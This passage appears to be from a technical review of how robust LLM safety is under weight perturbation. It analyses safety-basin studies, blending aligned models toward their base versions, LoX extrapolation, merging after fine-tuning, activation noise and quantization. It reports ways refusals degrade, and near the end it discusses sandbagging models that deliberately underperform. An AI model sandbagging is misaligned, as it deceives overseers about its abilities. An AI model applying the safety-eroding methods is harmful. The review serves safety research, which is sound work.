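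Chen and colleagues must have tried at least 44 directions to show, with 99% confidence, that at least 90% of directions are safe for Qwen2.5-7B at a noise scale of 0.01. At a scale of 0.02, their lower bound is 65%. The true share of safe directions could be well above that, so the bound doesn't mean that 35% are unsafe.

Peng and colleagues chose three directions for the narrower purpose of getting a stable average score. An average can settle quickly even if a few directions are much worse than the rest. Bach and colleagues' 100 directions make the average more precise, but without the spread of the individual results, we can't tell how many directions share the typical shape.

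The bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes nothing about how a model responds to noise. A random step moves the weights a little along every direction. If k equally steep directions cause all the damage, then across small random steps of the same length, the standard deviation of the damage is about √(2/k) times its mean. That is 141% of the mean for one steep direction and 10% for 200. Similar results from eight random directions would therefore suggest that many steep directions contribute to the damage, and a ninth random direction would then probably give a similar result. This argument holds only for small steps, and the edge of the basin may be too far away for it to apply.

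Safety can also differ between the two halves of a line, as it did for Llama 2 at α = −0.25 and α = 0.25. A plot of only positive α values, or a score that averages the two sides, would hide the closer edge of the basin.

Sampling more directions only adds more random ones, so even a bound of 99.9% would not rule out the harmful directions that an optimizer can find, which Chen and colleagues call worst-case directions.

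### The width of a basin depends on the units

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling two neighboring layers can change how fragile a network appears without changing what it computes. The paper dealt with image classifiers and similar networks, at a time when many researchers hoped that flatness would explain why some networks do well on new data.

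Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose that it works perfectly when their product is 1. Its error is

½ (θ₁θ₂ − 1)²

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same network, because both products are 1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight at (1, 1) makes the product 1.1 and the error 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) makes the product 2 and the error 0.5, a hundred times larger. The steepest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, rescaling can make the steepest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the curvature there isn't zero in every direction.

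They also prove a result about volume that bears directly on the formal definition of a safety basin. The weight settings in a small box around the trained network all have nearly the same error. Multiplying one layer by a large enough constant and dividing the other by it moves the box to a new place that doesn't overlap the old one. If the layer with more weights is the one multiplied, the new box is at least as big. Repeating this gives an endless series of boxes, connected by the rescaling. The connected region of low error around every such minimum therefore has infinite volume.

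Bach and colleagues also define a safety basin as a connected region, and rescaling can't change a model's replies. Language models use different units, but they allow similar rescaling around their normalization steps, so their safety basins should have infinite volume too, apart from the limits of computer arithmetic. VISAGE averages the safety margin over a chosen range of α, so it doesn't measure the basin's volume, although Bach and colleagues say it does. A basin's width is meaningful only along particular directions and in particular units of measurement.

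Li and colleagues showed that this problem arises in practice. They trained a nine-layer image classifier with small batches of 128 examples and with large batches of 8,192. On a plot without rescaling, the small-batch network sat in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one. They then repeated the training with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and the ranking reversed. Small batches mean more updates, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch network's weights more, and the same noise was larger relative to them. The small-batch network made fewer errors on new images both with and without weight decay.

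Making the noise proportional to the weights removes the difference in the two-weight example, because raising the second weight by 10% gives a product of 1.1 from either setting. Layer-wise scaling corrects for differences in size between layers, but not between neurons in the same layer. If one neuron's incoming weights are a tenth the size of its neighbors', the noise is about ten times as large relative to its weights as it is for the neighbors. Scaling the noise to each neuron's incoming weights fixes this but leaves a similar mismatch in its outgoing weights.

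Absolute noise can also reverse a comparison between language models. Suppose model A has weights with a typical size of 0.02 and loses its safety at α = 0.3, while model B has weights with a typical size of 0.04 and loses its safety at α = 0.2. Model A has the wider basin in relative units, but in absolute units its edge is at σ = 0.006 and B's is at σ = 0.008, so B's basin is wider. Chen and colleagues used absolute noise, so the narrow basin they found in a Mistral model could be partly due to smaller weights.

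Converting the units gives another reason to doubt the reported result that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its safety in over 90% of directions at a noise scale of 0.01. In a layer with weights of typical size 0.02, that scale is equivalent to α = 0.5, at which Llama-2-7B-chat produced broken text. For the result to hold, Qwen2.5-7B would have to be far more robust than Llama 2 or have much larger weights.

Relative noise is better for comparing models, but absolute noise is more like fine-tuning in how it spreads changes over the layers. AdamW, the optimizer that Peng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, moves each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the weight's size. The scale of the weights also affects fine-tuning. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling changes the slope of the error as well as its curvature, so two networks with identical outputs can respond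 differently to further training.

### What a slice leaves out

A surface plot shows only slightly more of weight space than a line plot does, because the space has billions of dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, a random slice with k axes captures, on average, a fraction k/n of the squared length of any direction fixed in advance. A plot would need about 67 million random axes to capture a tenth of the length of such a direction in Llama-2-7B. Peng and colleagues found that line plots and surface plots ranked their four models in the same order, and used line plots from then on because those were faster.

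The scores from line and surface plots are still not interchangeable. At the corner of a surface plot where α and β are both 0.5, the model has moved by about 0.71 times the size of its weights, farther than at any point on the line.

A random slice does show the average curvature, as in the earlier calculation with the Fisher information matrix. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, worked this out for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of a network's error. These curvatures can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. Suppose that at some point the surface curves upward in 510 directions and downward, equally strongly, in 490. The average curvature is slightly positive, so a random slice would on average look nearly flat, curve gently upward and not show the 490 downward directions.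 Such a point is a saddle, and Böttcher and Wheeler show that random slices usually misrepresent saddles as minima, maxima or flat ground.

Li and colleagues had already warned that a slice can look like a bowl when the full surface is not one. They described the curvatures in the plot as weighted averages of the true curvatures. Böttcher and Wheeler correct this for two-dimensional plots, where the weighted averages are of the Hessian's entries, but the warning is still valid. To check whether their own plots hid anything important, Li and colleagues calculated the most positive and most negative curvatures at each point. In the parts that looked like bowls, the negative curvatures were insignificant. For one network, they were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large region. A random slice can therefore represent the surface fairly, but a separate calculation is needed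 to check whether it does.

A plot of a safety basin could likewise miss a few steep directions that lead quickly to compliance. *AsFT* builds this limitation into its definition of the basin, which is the set of points (α, β), within fixed limits on a slice through two random directions, where ASR stays below a threshold. Another draw of the directions could give the same model a different basin. The definition also doesn't require the safe points to be connected, so it would include a safe region cut off from the rest by unsafe points.

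Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting along the directions with the most positive and most negative curvature. An algorithm can find these by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without storing the whole matrix. They tried this on image classifiers with up to about 7 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama-2-7B. The method can't be applied directly to a language model's ASR, which moves in jumps of 1/80 and is flat in between, so it has no useful second derivatives. The researcher has to search with a smooth measure instead, such as the log-probability of a compliant reply, and then measure ASR along the directions found.

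### A checklist for safety landscapes

The following points apply both to reading a published landscape and to making a new one.

- Separate refusing, complying and broken replies, and read some replies from each part of the line.
- State the judge, the system prompt, the chat template and whether the model sampled its words.
- Plot a smooth measure, such as the probability of refusing, next to ASR. Add points near the edge before calling it sharp.
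- Give the number of requests and how they were chosen. A count of 0 out of 80 means "below about 4%".
- Show every direction separately, with both signs of α. Forty-four agreeing directions support "over 90%" at 99% confidence, and three do not.
- Give the noise in relative and absolute units, with the typical weight size in each layer, and list any weights that received no noise.
- Include at least one direction chosen to do harm. If all the directions are random, describe the result as typical behavior under noise.

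## How does safety change on the line between a base model and its aligned version?

Researchers don't need an optimizer to find one direction that weakens an aligned model's safety. The line back to its base model must do so sooner or later, because the base model was never trained to refuse. A random step has almost no component along this line, so plots of random directions say little about it. The models on the line are

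θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_base + t θ_aligned

The base model is at t = 0 and the aligned model is at t = 1. At t = 0.9, each weight has nine tenths of the change that alignment made to it. Values of t above 1 continue past the aligned model in the same direction.

### Why blending two models can work at all

Averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. In the earlier example, where the network works when the product of its two weights is 1, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both perfect. Their midpoint is (5.5, 0.55), whose product is about 3 and whose error is 2.05. If we replace the second setting with (1.1, 0.909), which is also perfect but much closer to (1, 1), the error at the midpoint is only about 0.000003.

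In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when blending works in image classifiers. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. Then they tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the two copies' weights. The error barrier is the highest error on the line between the copies minus the average error at its ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero.

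When the copies separated before any training, all but the smallest network had a large barrier, where error rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared once copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, shared the first 3% of training, or copies of the larger ResNet-50 shared the first 20%. This is likely because early training settles which unit does which job, so averaging the copies later combines units that do the same job. This fits a result by Ainsworth and colleagues, described in *BUMP* (2026), in which reordering one network's units to match the other's removed the barrier.

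A base model and its aligned version share all of pretraining, so one would expect no barrier between them. However, Frankle and colleagues compared two models trained from a common ancestor, not an ancestor with its descendant. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its tests of Google's Gemma-3-12B, a blend at t = 0.4 scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which was higher than both the base version (42.4%) and the instruct version (39.8%).

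The barrier formula is less useful for safety, because it assumes that the two ends perform about equally well. Suppose ASR falls steadily from 90% at the base model to 2% at the aligned one. Subtracting the average of the ends (46%) from the highest value (90%) gives a barrier of 44 points, even though no blend is less safe than the base model. Checking where on the line ASR falls, and whether any blend is less safe than the base model, is more informative.

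### The path from Llama 2 to Llama 2 chat

Peng and colleagues measured ASR along the line from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B-chat. The chat model uses a template that marks the user's turn and includes a system prompt, whereas the base model continues plain text, so they tested the whole line in both formats. The chat model's ASR was far lower than the base model's in both. With the chat template, ASR also stayed at the chat model's level for some distance as the weights moved back toward the base model.

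The template makes the curve unreliable at the base model's end. The base model repeated the system prompt, and the keyword search counted those repetitions as refusals, so its attack success rate (ASR) was below 100% even though it hadn't refused anything.

This error understates how much alignment changed. It could also affect blends partway along the line, since the published curve doesn't show at what value of t the echoes stop. Echoes are unlikely to explain the flat stretch near the chat model, which writes real refusals. Dropping the template removes the problem but tests the chat model outside the format it was trained in. A cleaner experiment would keep the template, remove the safety wording from the system prompt, and have a classifier judge the replies.

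The flat stretch has to end before the base model. Wang measured the whole line for Llama-3.1-8B at only 0.045 times the size of the base weights. Llama-2-7B-chat still refused to write a virus tutorial after a move of 0.25 in a random direction. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the safe region is several times narrower toward the base model than in a typical random direction.

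### Newer models show a different pattern

Hu and colleagues also tested safety along the line for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, using ToxiGen and WMDP rather than measuring refusals. ToxiGen is a hate-speech test on which a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and a higher score means the model knows more. The last column shows Gemma's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

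| t | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 77.1 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changes along the line. ToxiGen scores have no flat stretch near the aligned end. Undoing a tenth of the alignment change removes about two thirds of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's, while Gemma follows instructions almost as well as before. If this is right, a blend of the two models can have an instruct model's skills but safety close to a base model's.

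The jump may not come from the weights alone. Gemma's ToxiGen score is exactly 43.2 for the base model and the first three blends, probably because the test is stuck at its floor rather than because the four models are equally toxic. Gemma's calibration error on MMLU-Pro, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, also jumps in the last tenth of the line. It rises by 0.035 from t = 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1, and by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. A difference in prompt format between the blends and the official instruct model could cause such a jump. Hu and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's prompting settings but don't specify whether every model on the line received the same chat format.

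They also argue that any blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but their own results don't quite support this. Every Qwen blend scored slightly worse than the base model on ToxiGen, and every Gemma blend scored higher on hazardous knowledge. The differences are small, but averaging weights doesn't guarantee that the result is as safe as the less safe of the two models.

### Going past the aligned model

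If moving toward the base model makes a model less safe, moving the other way might make it safer. *LoX*, short for Low-Rank Extrapolation, does this for part of the alignment change. For each weight matrix, it computes ΔW, the aligned weights minus the base weights. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. LoX amplifies only the k largest:

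W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + c · P_k(ΔW)

P_k(ΔW) is the sum of those k patterns, and c sets how far to extend them. The researchers chose the smallest k for which adding only the k largest patterns to the base model brought its ASR within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For their main model, k was 6, out of as many as 4,096 patterns per matrix. They set c to 1.25, which raises these six patterns to 2.25 times their original strength and leaves the rest unchanged.

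For their main model, the LoX researchers aligned Llama-2-7B on 65,600 examples of human preferences instead of using Meta's chat version. They fine-tuned it with and without LoX on five datasets, then tested the resulting models on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 32% | 9% |
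| Dolly, general instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Pure Bad, 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Identity shifting, 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The model still learned its new task with LoX, solving 36.5% of the problems after training on GSM8K, compared with 37.1% without LoX. But the protection varied a lot. The identity-shifting figure is an average of three runs that ended at 12%, 38% and 77%. On a Llama 2 model aligned with only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the same attack's ASR from 69.3% to 81.3%. On two Mistral models, it lowered ASR after Alpaca training by just three points each, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%.

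*LoX* attributes the gains to moving the model into a flatter zone. Its evidence is a plot of attack success rate, with one axis along the extension and the other along the average direction of fine-tuning. The original aligned model lies in a narrow valley, while the extended model lies in a broader area where the rate is low, so the same fine-tuning step leaves the extended model safe.

This is reasonable evidence that LoX moves the model away from one particular edge. It is weaker evidence of flatness in general, since the plots cover only two fine-tuning datasets and no random or worst-case directions. The fine-tuned models also lie outside the plotted plane, so the markers show the nearest points in it, where ASR may differ from that of the actual models. Extension also doesn't seem to move the model steadily away from danger, since with a smaller extension (c = 0.5) the identity-shifting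 attack reached 97.6% ASR, higher than with no extension.

Measured safety also depends on the choice of judge. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so broken text tends to count as safe, and a region where the model has stopped working could look safe. Even at the recommended setting, some of LoX's published refusals consist of "No" or "None", and at c = 1.5 the replies become garbled.

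Ordinary answers also get worse. On a five-point scale, the main model's helpfulness, measured before any fine-tuning, fell from 2.08 to 1.79 at c = 1.25 and to 1.63 at c = 1.5. Extending the whole of ΔW, which is the same as moving to t = 2.25 on the original line, lowered helpfulness to 1.53. A Mistral model wrote nonsense at the standard setting, so the researchers reduced c to 0.5.

Hu and colleagues report results for Gemma-3-12B beyond the instruct model, which is at t = 1. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, was 75.4% at t = 1.1, 58.8% at t = 1.5 and 10.3% at t = 2, where the alignment change is doubled. Its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% at t = 1 to 0.6% at t = 2. A model that can no longer follow instructions is of little use, even if it rarely complies with harmful ones.

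Other proposals use the alignment direction to restrict fine-tuning, as *AsFT* does, or try to widen the basin during training.

### Moving a fine-tuned model part of the way back

The same arithmetic can partly undo fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three aligned models on harmless data and then blended each result with its aligned parent:

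θ(s) = θ_aligned + s (θ_fine-tuned − θ_aligned)

Here s is the share of the fine-tuning change that remains. They used LoRA, so the blend for each matrix is W + sBA, which scales down the adapter. They tried values of s from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best task score on held-out data, without considering safety. The table gives results for some of their models and tasks. ASR is measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, using a classifier to score the responses.

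| Model and task | Task score: aligned, fine-tuned, blended | ASR: aligned, fine-tuned, blended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 | 1.2%, 38.9%, 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3%, 67.8%, 69.2% | 1.2%, 12.4%, 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2%, 65.9%, 67.0% | 9.1%, 17.9%, 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 0.936, 0.937, 0.949 | 9.1%, 8.1%, 9.4% |

In the first three rows, the blend is better at the task than the fully fine-tuned model and much safer, so at least some of the safety was lost without any gain in skill. In the last row, fine-tuning had done no measurable harm for blending to repair.

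The result depends on s. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, a method that blends along an arc instead of a straight line. On the medical task, the SLERP blend of Llama 3 scored slightly higher than the straight-line blend, at 0.579, but its ASR was 24.3% instead of 4.1%. The arc and the line almost coincide between two models this close together, so tuning on the validation data probably led to a different s. Choosing s by task score alone can therefore make a model much less safe for a tiny gain in skill. A developer could avoid this by also testing a few values of s for safety.

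Blending can also limit the side effects of extra safety training. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) blended adversarially trained models with the originals, using the largest share of the new weights, up to 0.5, that lowered the score on a common-sense test by no more than five points. This share was 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

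None of this stops someone who wants an unsafe model, since they have no reason to move it back. Farn and colleagues tested only harmless training data, so their results don't show how well blending works after harmful fine-tuning.

### What can a path show about how safety is stored?

An abrupt change in safety along the line could come from a few important weights or many minor ones, because every weight moves in proportion to t. Suppose the combined effect of a model's alignment changes equals t, and the model refuses when that effect exceeds 0.7. The attack success rate (ASR) then drops at t = 0.7 whether one weight contributes the whole effect or a thousand weights contribute a thousandth of it each. A gradual change is also ambiguous, since it could come from many requests that each switch abruptly at a different value of t.

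A flat stretch near the aligned model shows how much of the alignment change the model can lose before its refusals fail. In this example, the model refuses everywhere from 0.7 to 1, so it could lose 30% of the change and still refuse. Alignment training had moved the weights further than was necessary for the model to refuse these requests.

To learn where safety is stored, researchers have to move parts of the alignment change separately. *LoX* found that adding only the three to six largest patterns in each matrix of that change to a base model was enough to restore refusals on AdvBench. Those patterns may also affect other behavior.

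In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned aligned models on either mathematics or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the largest alignment patterns. This made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping an equally large part along random patterns. They then trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed the same alignment patterns from the update. Mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random patterns, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. The largest alignment patterns seem to be directions in which the model is easy to change, whether the change is useful or harmful.

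*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* proposes instead that safety occupies a distinct region of weight space that ordinary fine-tuning leaves largely undisturbed. One piece of evidence is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a much higher loss on harmful content than on ordinary text, both before and after fine-tuning. But this compares two kinds of text with the same weights, so it can't establish that safety and other skills lie in different regions.

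Safety is also hard to isolate on the line from base to aligned, because alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, separated these two stages of training in small models trained on artificial data. The safety stage made only small changes to the weights of the models' feed-forward layers, and these changes acted mainly on unsafe inputs. For a full-size model, the corresponding experiment would start the line at a version that already follows instructions but has had no safety training, and developers rarely publish that version.

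## Is safety more fragile than capability under the same perturbation?

Gemma-3-12B lost most of its gain on a hate-speech test while it could still follow instructions, as its weights were moved in a line back toward its base model. Moving the weights this way undoes all the changes alignment made, so it isn't a neutral test of whether safety fails first. Random noise is a fairer test because it doesn't target any particular skill. The two groups that have measured both safety and capability under random noise disagree.

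Peng and colleagues conclude that only safety has a basin, and that other abilities decline gradually as the noise grows. Chen and colleagues, however, find basins for every ability they tested, and in two of their three models safety is among the most robust.

### Two sets of capability landscapes

A capability landscape plots a skill, rather than safety, against position in weight space. Peng and colleagues plotted three for Llama-2-7B-chat along the same random direction, using questions on abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The curves had different shapes, and none had a sharp edge. The algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score was slightly better at α = 0.15 than with no noise. These two results don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that the peak is at the unperturbed model.

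Chen and colleagues measured basic ability with all of MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, safety with AdvBench, and coding with HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs that are run to see whether they work. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B model from Mistral, all four scores stayed almost level under small random changes to the weights, then collapsed as the changes grew larger.

The basic-ability basin was always the widest. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide and the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic-ability basin. Chen and colleagues infer that later fine-tuning is more likely to erode coding ability in Llama and Qwen, and safety in the Mistral model.

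### A weak score has little room to fall

Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A 7B model from 2023 probably starts not far above that in abstract algebra. If it starts at 30%, it can lose only five points before it is guessing. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so the 95% margin of error on a score of 30% is nine points, and even a sudden and complete loss of the skill would be hard to detect.

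The small peaks away from α = 0 are also unsurprising. Suppose noise flips ten of the 100 answers, with flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right equally likely. The standard deviation of the net change is then √10, or about three points. With 20 perturbed copies on the plot, one will quite often score that much higher than the original.

Scores also depend on how answers are collected. Researchers often score MMLU by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. This method always produces an answer, so a model that can write only broken text still scores about 25%. The same model can fall to zero if it has to write out its answer. Chen and colleagues scored written answers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

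So the three MMLU curves are weak evidence that capability has no basin. They cover one model and one direction, and on at least one of the subjects the model has little accuracy to lose. US history, with about 200 questions, is the best test of the three, and the only one for which Peng and colleagues mention no displaced peak.

### How rescaling can change the order

The four benchmarks in Chen's plots have different ranges, so the researchers stretched each curve to run from 0 (the best score on the plot) to 1 (the worst):

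rescaled loss = (best − score) / (best − worst)

On the flat part of the landscape, Qwen2.5-7B's raw scores were 1 for safety, 0.84 for mathematics and 0.76 for basic ability. The example below uses two of these scores as starting points, and its other scores are invented.

| | No noise | Some noise | Heavy noise | Raw loss at some noise | Rescaled loss at some noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
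| Basic ability | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Safety has lost more in raw points, but after rescaling, basic ability seems to have lost 1.5 times as much as safety. The order reverses because heavy noise lowers basic ability only to 0.25. If basic ability fell to zero, its rescaled loss would be 0.21, almost the same as safety's.

Rescaling also makes every curve reach 1 somewhere, even if the skill barely declined. A score that varied only between 27% and 33% would span the full height of the plot and look like a series of collapses. Rescaling can't explain Qwen's coding basin, because the raw scores show the skill disappearing by a noise scale of 0.006. It might explain part of an apparent edge when only the rescaled curve is available for a skill.

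Rescaling stretches a curve vertically but not horizontally. If two curves drop sharply at different noise levels, the one that drops at the lower level will still do so after rescaling. The large gap between safety and basic ability in the Mistral model should therefore remain, whereas a small difference between two sloping curves might not.

### Different noise, different shapes

Peng's group used relative noise, up to α = 0.5. Chen's group used absolute noise, up to σ = 0.004 for Llama and Mistral and σ = 0.01 for Qwen. For weights with a typical size of 0.02, those limits are equivalent to α = 0.2 and α = 0.5.

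Absolute noise does the most damage to the layers with the smallest weights. If every skill depends on a few such layers and they fail early, all the skills would collapse together and their basins would have similar edges. Relative noise spreads the damage more evenly and might let skills decline at different rates. No one seems to have tested this by applying both kinds of noise to the same model.

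In each of Chen's plots, every skill is tested under the same noise, so the choice of units can't make one skill's basin look wider by stretching its axis. But noise of a fixed absolute size changes large weights proportionally less, which can make a skill that relies on layers with large weights look more robust. The order of the basins therefore applies to absolute noise, and might change under noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights.

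It is also unclear whether Qwen loses safety or coding ability first, because the study's figures for the width of its safety basin conflict. Only the largest figure, σ = 0.01, would clearly mean that Qwen remains safe after its coding ability is gone, and that figure is the least plausible.

### Can refusals outlast the rest of the model?

Chen and colleagues say the safety, coding and mathematics basins lie inside the basic-ability basin. They suggest that pretraining creates the large basin and later training forms the smaller ones within it. Part of this nesting comes from the scoring. If a judge counts broken text as unsafe, a model that can no longer write also fails the safety test. The test then limits the safety basin to about the width of the basic-ability basin, and the safety basins of Llama and Qwen reach that limit.

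The tasks also differ in how much text has to be right. Suppose noise gives every word a 0.5% chance of going fatally wrong. The chance that n words all survive is

0.995ⁿ

If a perturbed model has a 99.5% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it has a 97.5% chance of getting the five words that open a refusal right and a 37% chance of getting a 200-word program right. Coding would look far more fragile than safety even though the noise had done the same damage per word. An MMLU answer is only one letter, which may be why the MMLU basin is always the widest.

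Whether safety or capability fails first matters for misuse. Writing a usable virus tutorial is more like coding than like answering a multiple-choice question. If noise destroys a model's coding before its refusals, as it seems to in Llama and Qwen, the copies that stop refusing are poor assistants. The Mistral model has a range of noise where refusals fail but basic ability remains. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusals failed before simple arithmetic when the weights moved one way along the line, and after it when they moved the other way, so the order can depend on the direction even in a single model.

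A claim about which skill usually fails first therefore needs evidence from many directions. If either order were equally likely, three directions would all agree a quarter of the time. Six would all agree only 3% of the time, so six is the smallest number that could give a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

### Why would a capability have a basin?

Chen and colleagues have no firm answer. They point out that removing some of a language model's modules has little effect, but removing more soon leaves it unable to hold a conversation. This suggests that the model has spare capacity, which compensates for the lost modules until too many are gone.

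Chen and colleagues also propose that symmetries help. An attention head, the part of a layer that determines which earlier words matter, compares two lists of numbers called the query and the key. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves the comparison unchanged, so many nearby settings of the weights give the same model. They suggest that these equivalent settings might form a subspace with nearly as many dimensions as weight space itself.

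Symmetries in the weights are unlikely to explain the basin, because they cover too few directions. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, and each head's queries and keys have 128 entries. Rotations in 128 dimensions have 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 degrees of freedom, or 8.3 million across all the heads. That is about 0.1% of the model's 6.7 billion dimensions, so only about 0.1% of a random step's squared length lies along them. Reordering units adds no directions, because it jumps between separate points. Spare capacity is the better explanation, though it doesn't predict where the basin's edge is or which skill reaches its edge first.

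### Noise in activations is a different test

Several recent studies add noise to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. These results often appear alongside results on weight noise, but the two can't be pooled. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. With noise N in the weights, the output becomes

(W + N)x = Wx + Nx

With noise e in the activations, it becomes Wx + e.

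Weight noise and activation noise have similar effects on one word in one layer. If the weights W have typical size r and behave roughly like random numbers, each entry of the layer's output Wx has typical size r‖x‖, and each entry of Nx, the change caused by the weight noise N, has typical size σ‖x‖. The ratio of the change to the output is σ/r, which is α. So weight noise at α = 0.05 disturbs a single layer's output about as much as activation noise 5% as large as that output.

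Weight noise and activation noise behave differently over a whole reply. The researcher draws the weight noise N once, so the altered model makes the same error every time it gets the same input. The altered model is a new point in weight space, which may be inside or outside the safety basin. Activation noise is usually drawn again for every word. If it has a 1% chance of disrupting a refusal at each word, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 words is 39%. Activation noise doesn't change the weights, so it can't show how wide a safety basin is.

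Shahani and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models. The rate of harmful output rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety can fail before a demanding skill does. Unlike in the coding comparison, the difference can't be due to refusals being longer than the reasoning. However, the study perturbed only activations, not weights.

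*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* similarly finds that subtle changes to a model's intermediate activations can undermine its safety, even though training had changed how it replies to ordinary prompts. The paper also reports that training models while perturbing their layers produced promising gains in robustness without a loss of general ability. If such training can repair safety without affecting other skills, the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train refusals.

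*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) tests both kinds of noise on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also reports results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In the Llama model, ASR rose under weight noise, activation noise and quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Stronger perturbations raised ASR more, especially four-bit quantization of both weights and activations. Because that setting perturbs both, its effect isn't evidence about weights alone.

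Rounding weights to four bits is a fairly large move. Four bits allow 16 values. If these are evenly spaced and span three times the weights' typical size, r, in either direction, the gap between them is 0.4r. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of 0.4r/√12, or about 0.12r, which is about the same size as random noise at α = 0.12. Unlike random noise, the error depends on the weights themselves.

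If a safety basin were flat, small weight noise would not raise the attack success rate (ASR). *Aligned but Fragile* reports a rise, which means that either the noise reached the basin's edge or the basin's floor is sloped. The rise alone doesn't show that safety is more fragile than capability, because capability would also have to drop less under the same noise.

The two studies of noise also differ on whether more safety training helps. In *Aligned but Fragile*, 100 further steps of ordinary safety training substantially lowered ASR in every setting, with and without noise, and the result was similar in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Shahani and colleagues found that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. The extra steps in the first study may have helped because the models had too little safety training to begin with. Either way, how fragile safety looks depends on the training recipe,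 and a result from one or two models may not hold for others.

### When noise raises a capability score

A skill can also seem to improve under noise. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* examined models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A developer can induce this behavior, or it can arise without the developer intending it. As the title indicates, noise can reveal abilities that sandbagging had hidden.

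Refusals fail in a similar way. In both cases the model can do something but tends not to, and noise disrupts that tendency while the ability survives. This supports the idea that behavior that holds back an ability can be more fragile than the ability itself.

The size of the improvement can overstate a sandbagging model's hidden skill. Suppose the model scores 5% on a four-option test by avoiding the right answers. Noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25% without revealing any knowledge. Only the part of the score above 25% is good evidence of a hidden skill.

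### Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile?

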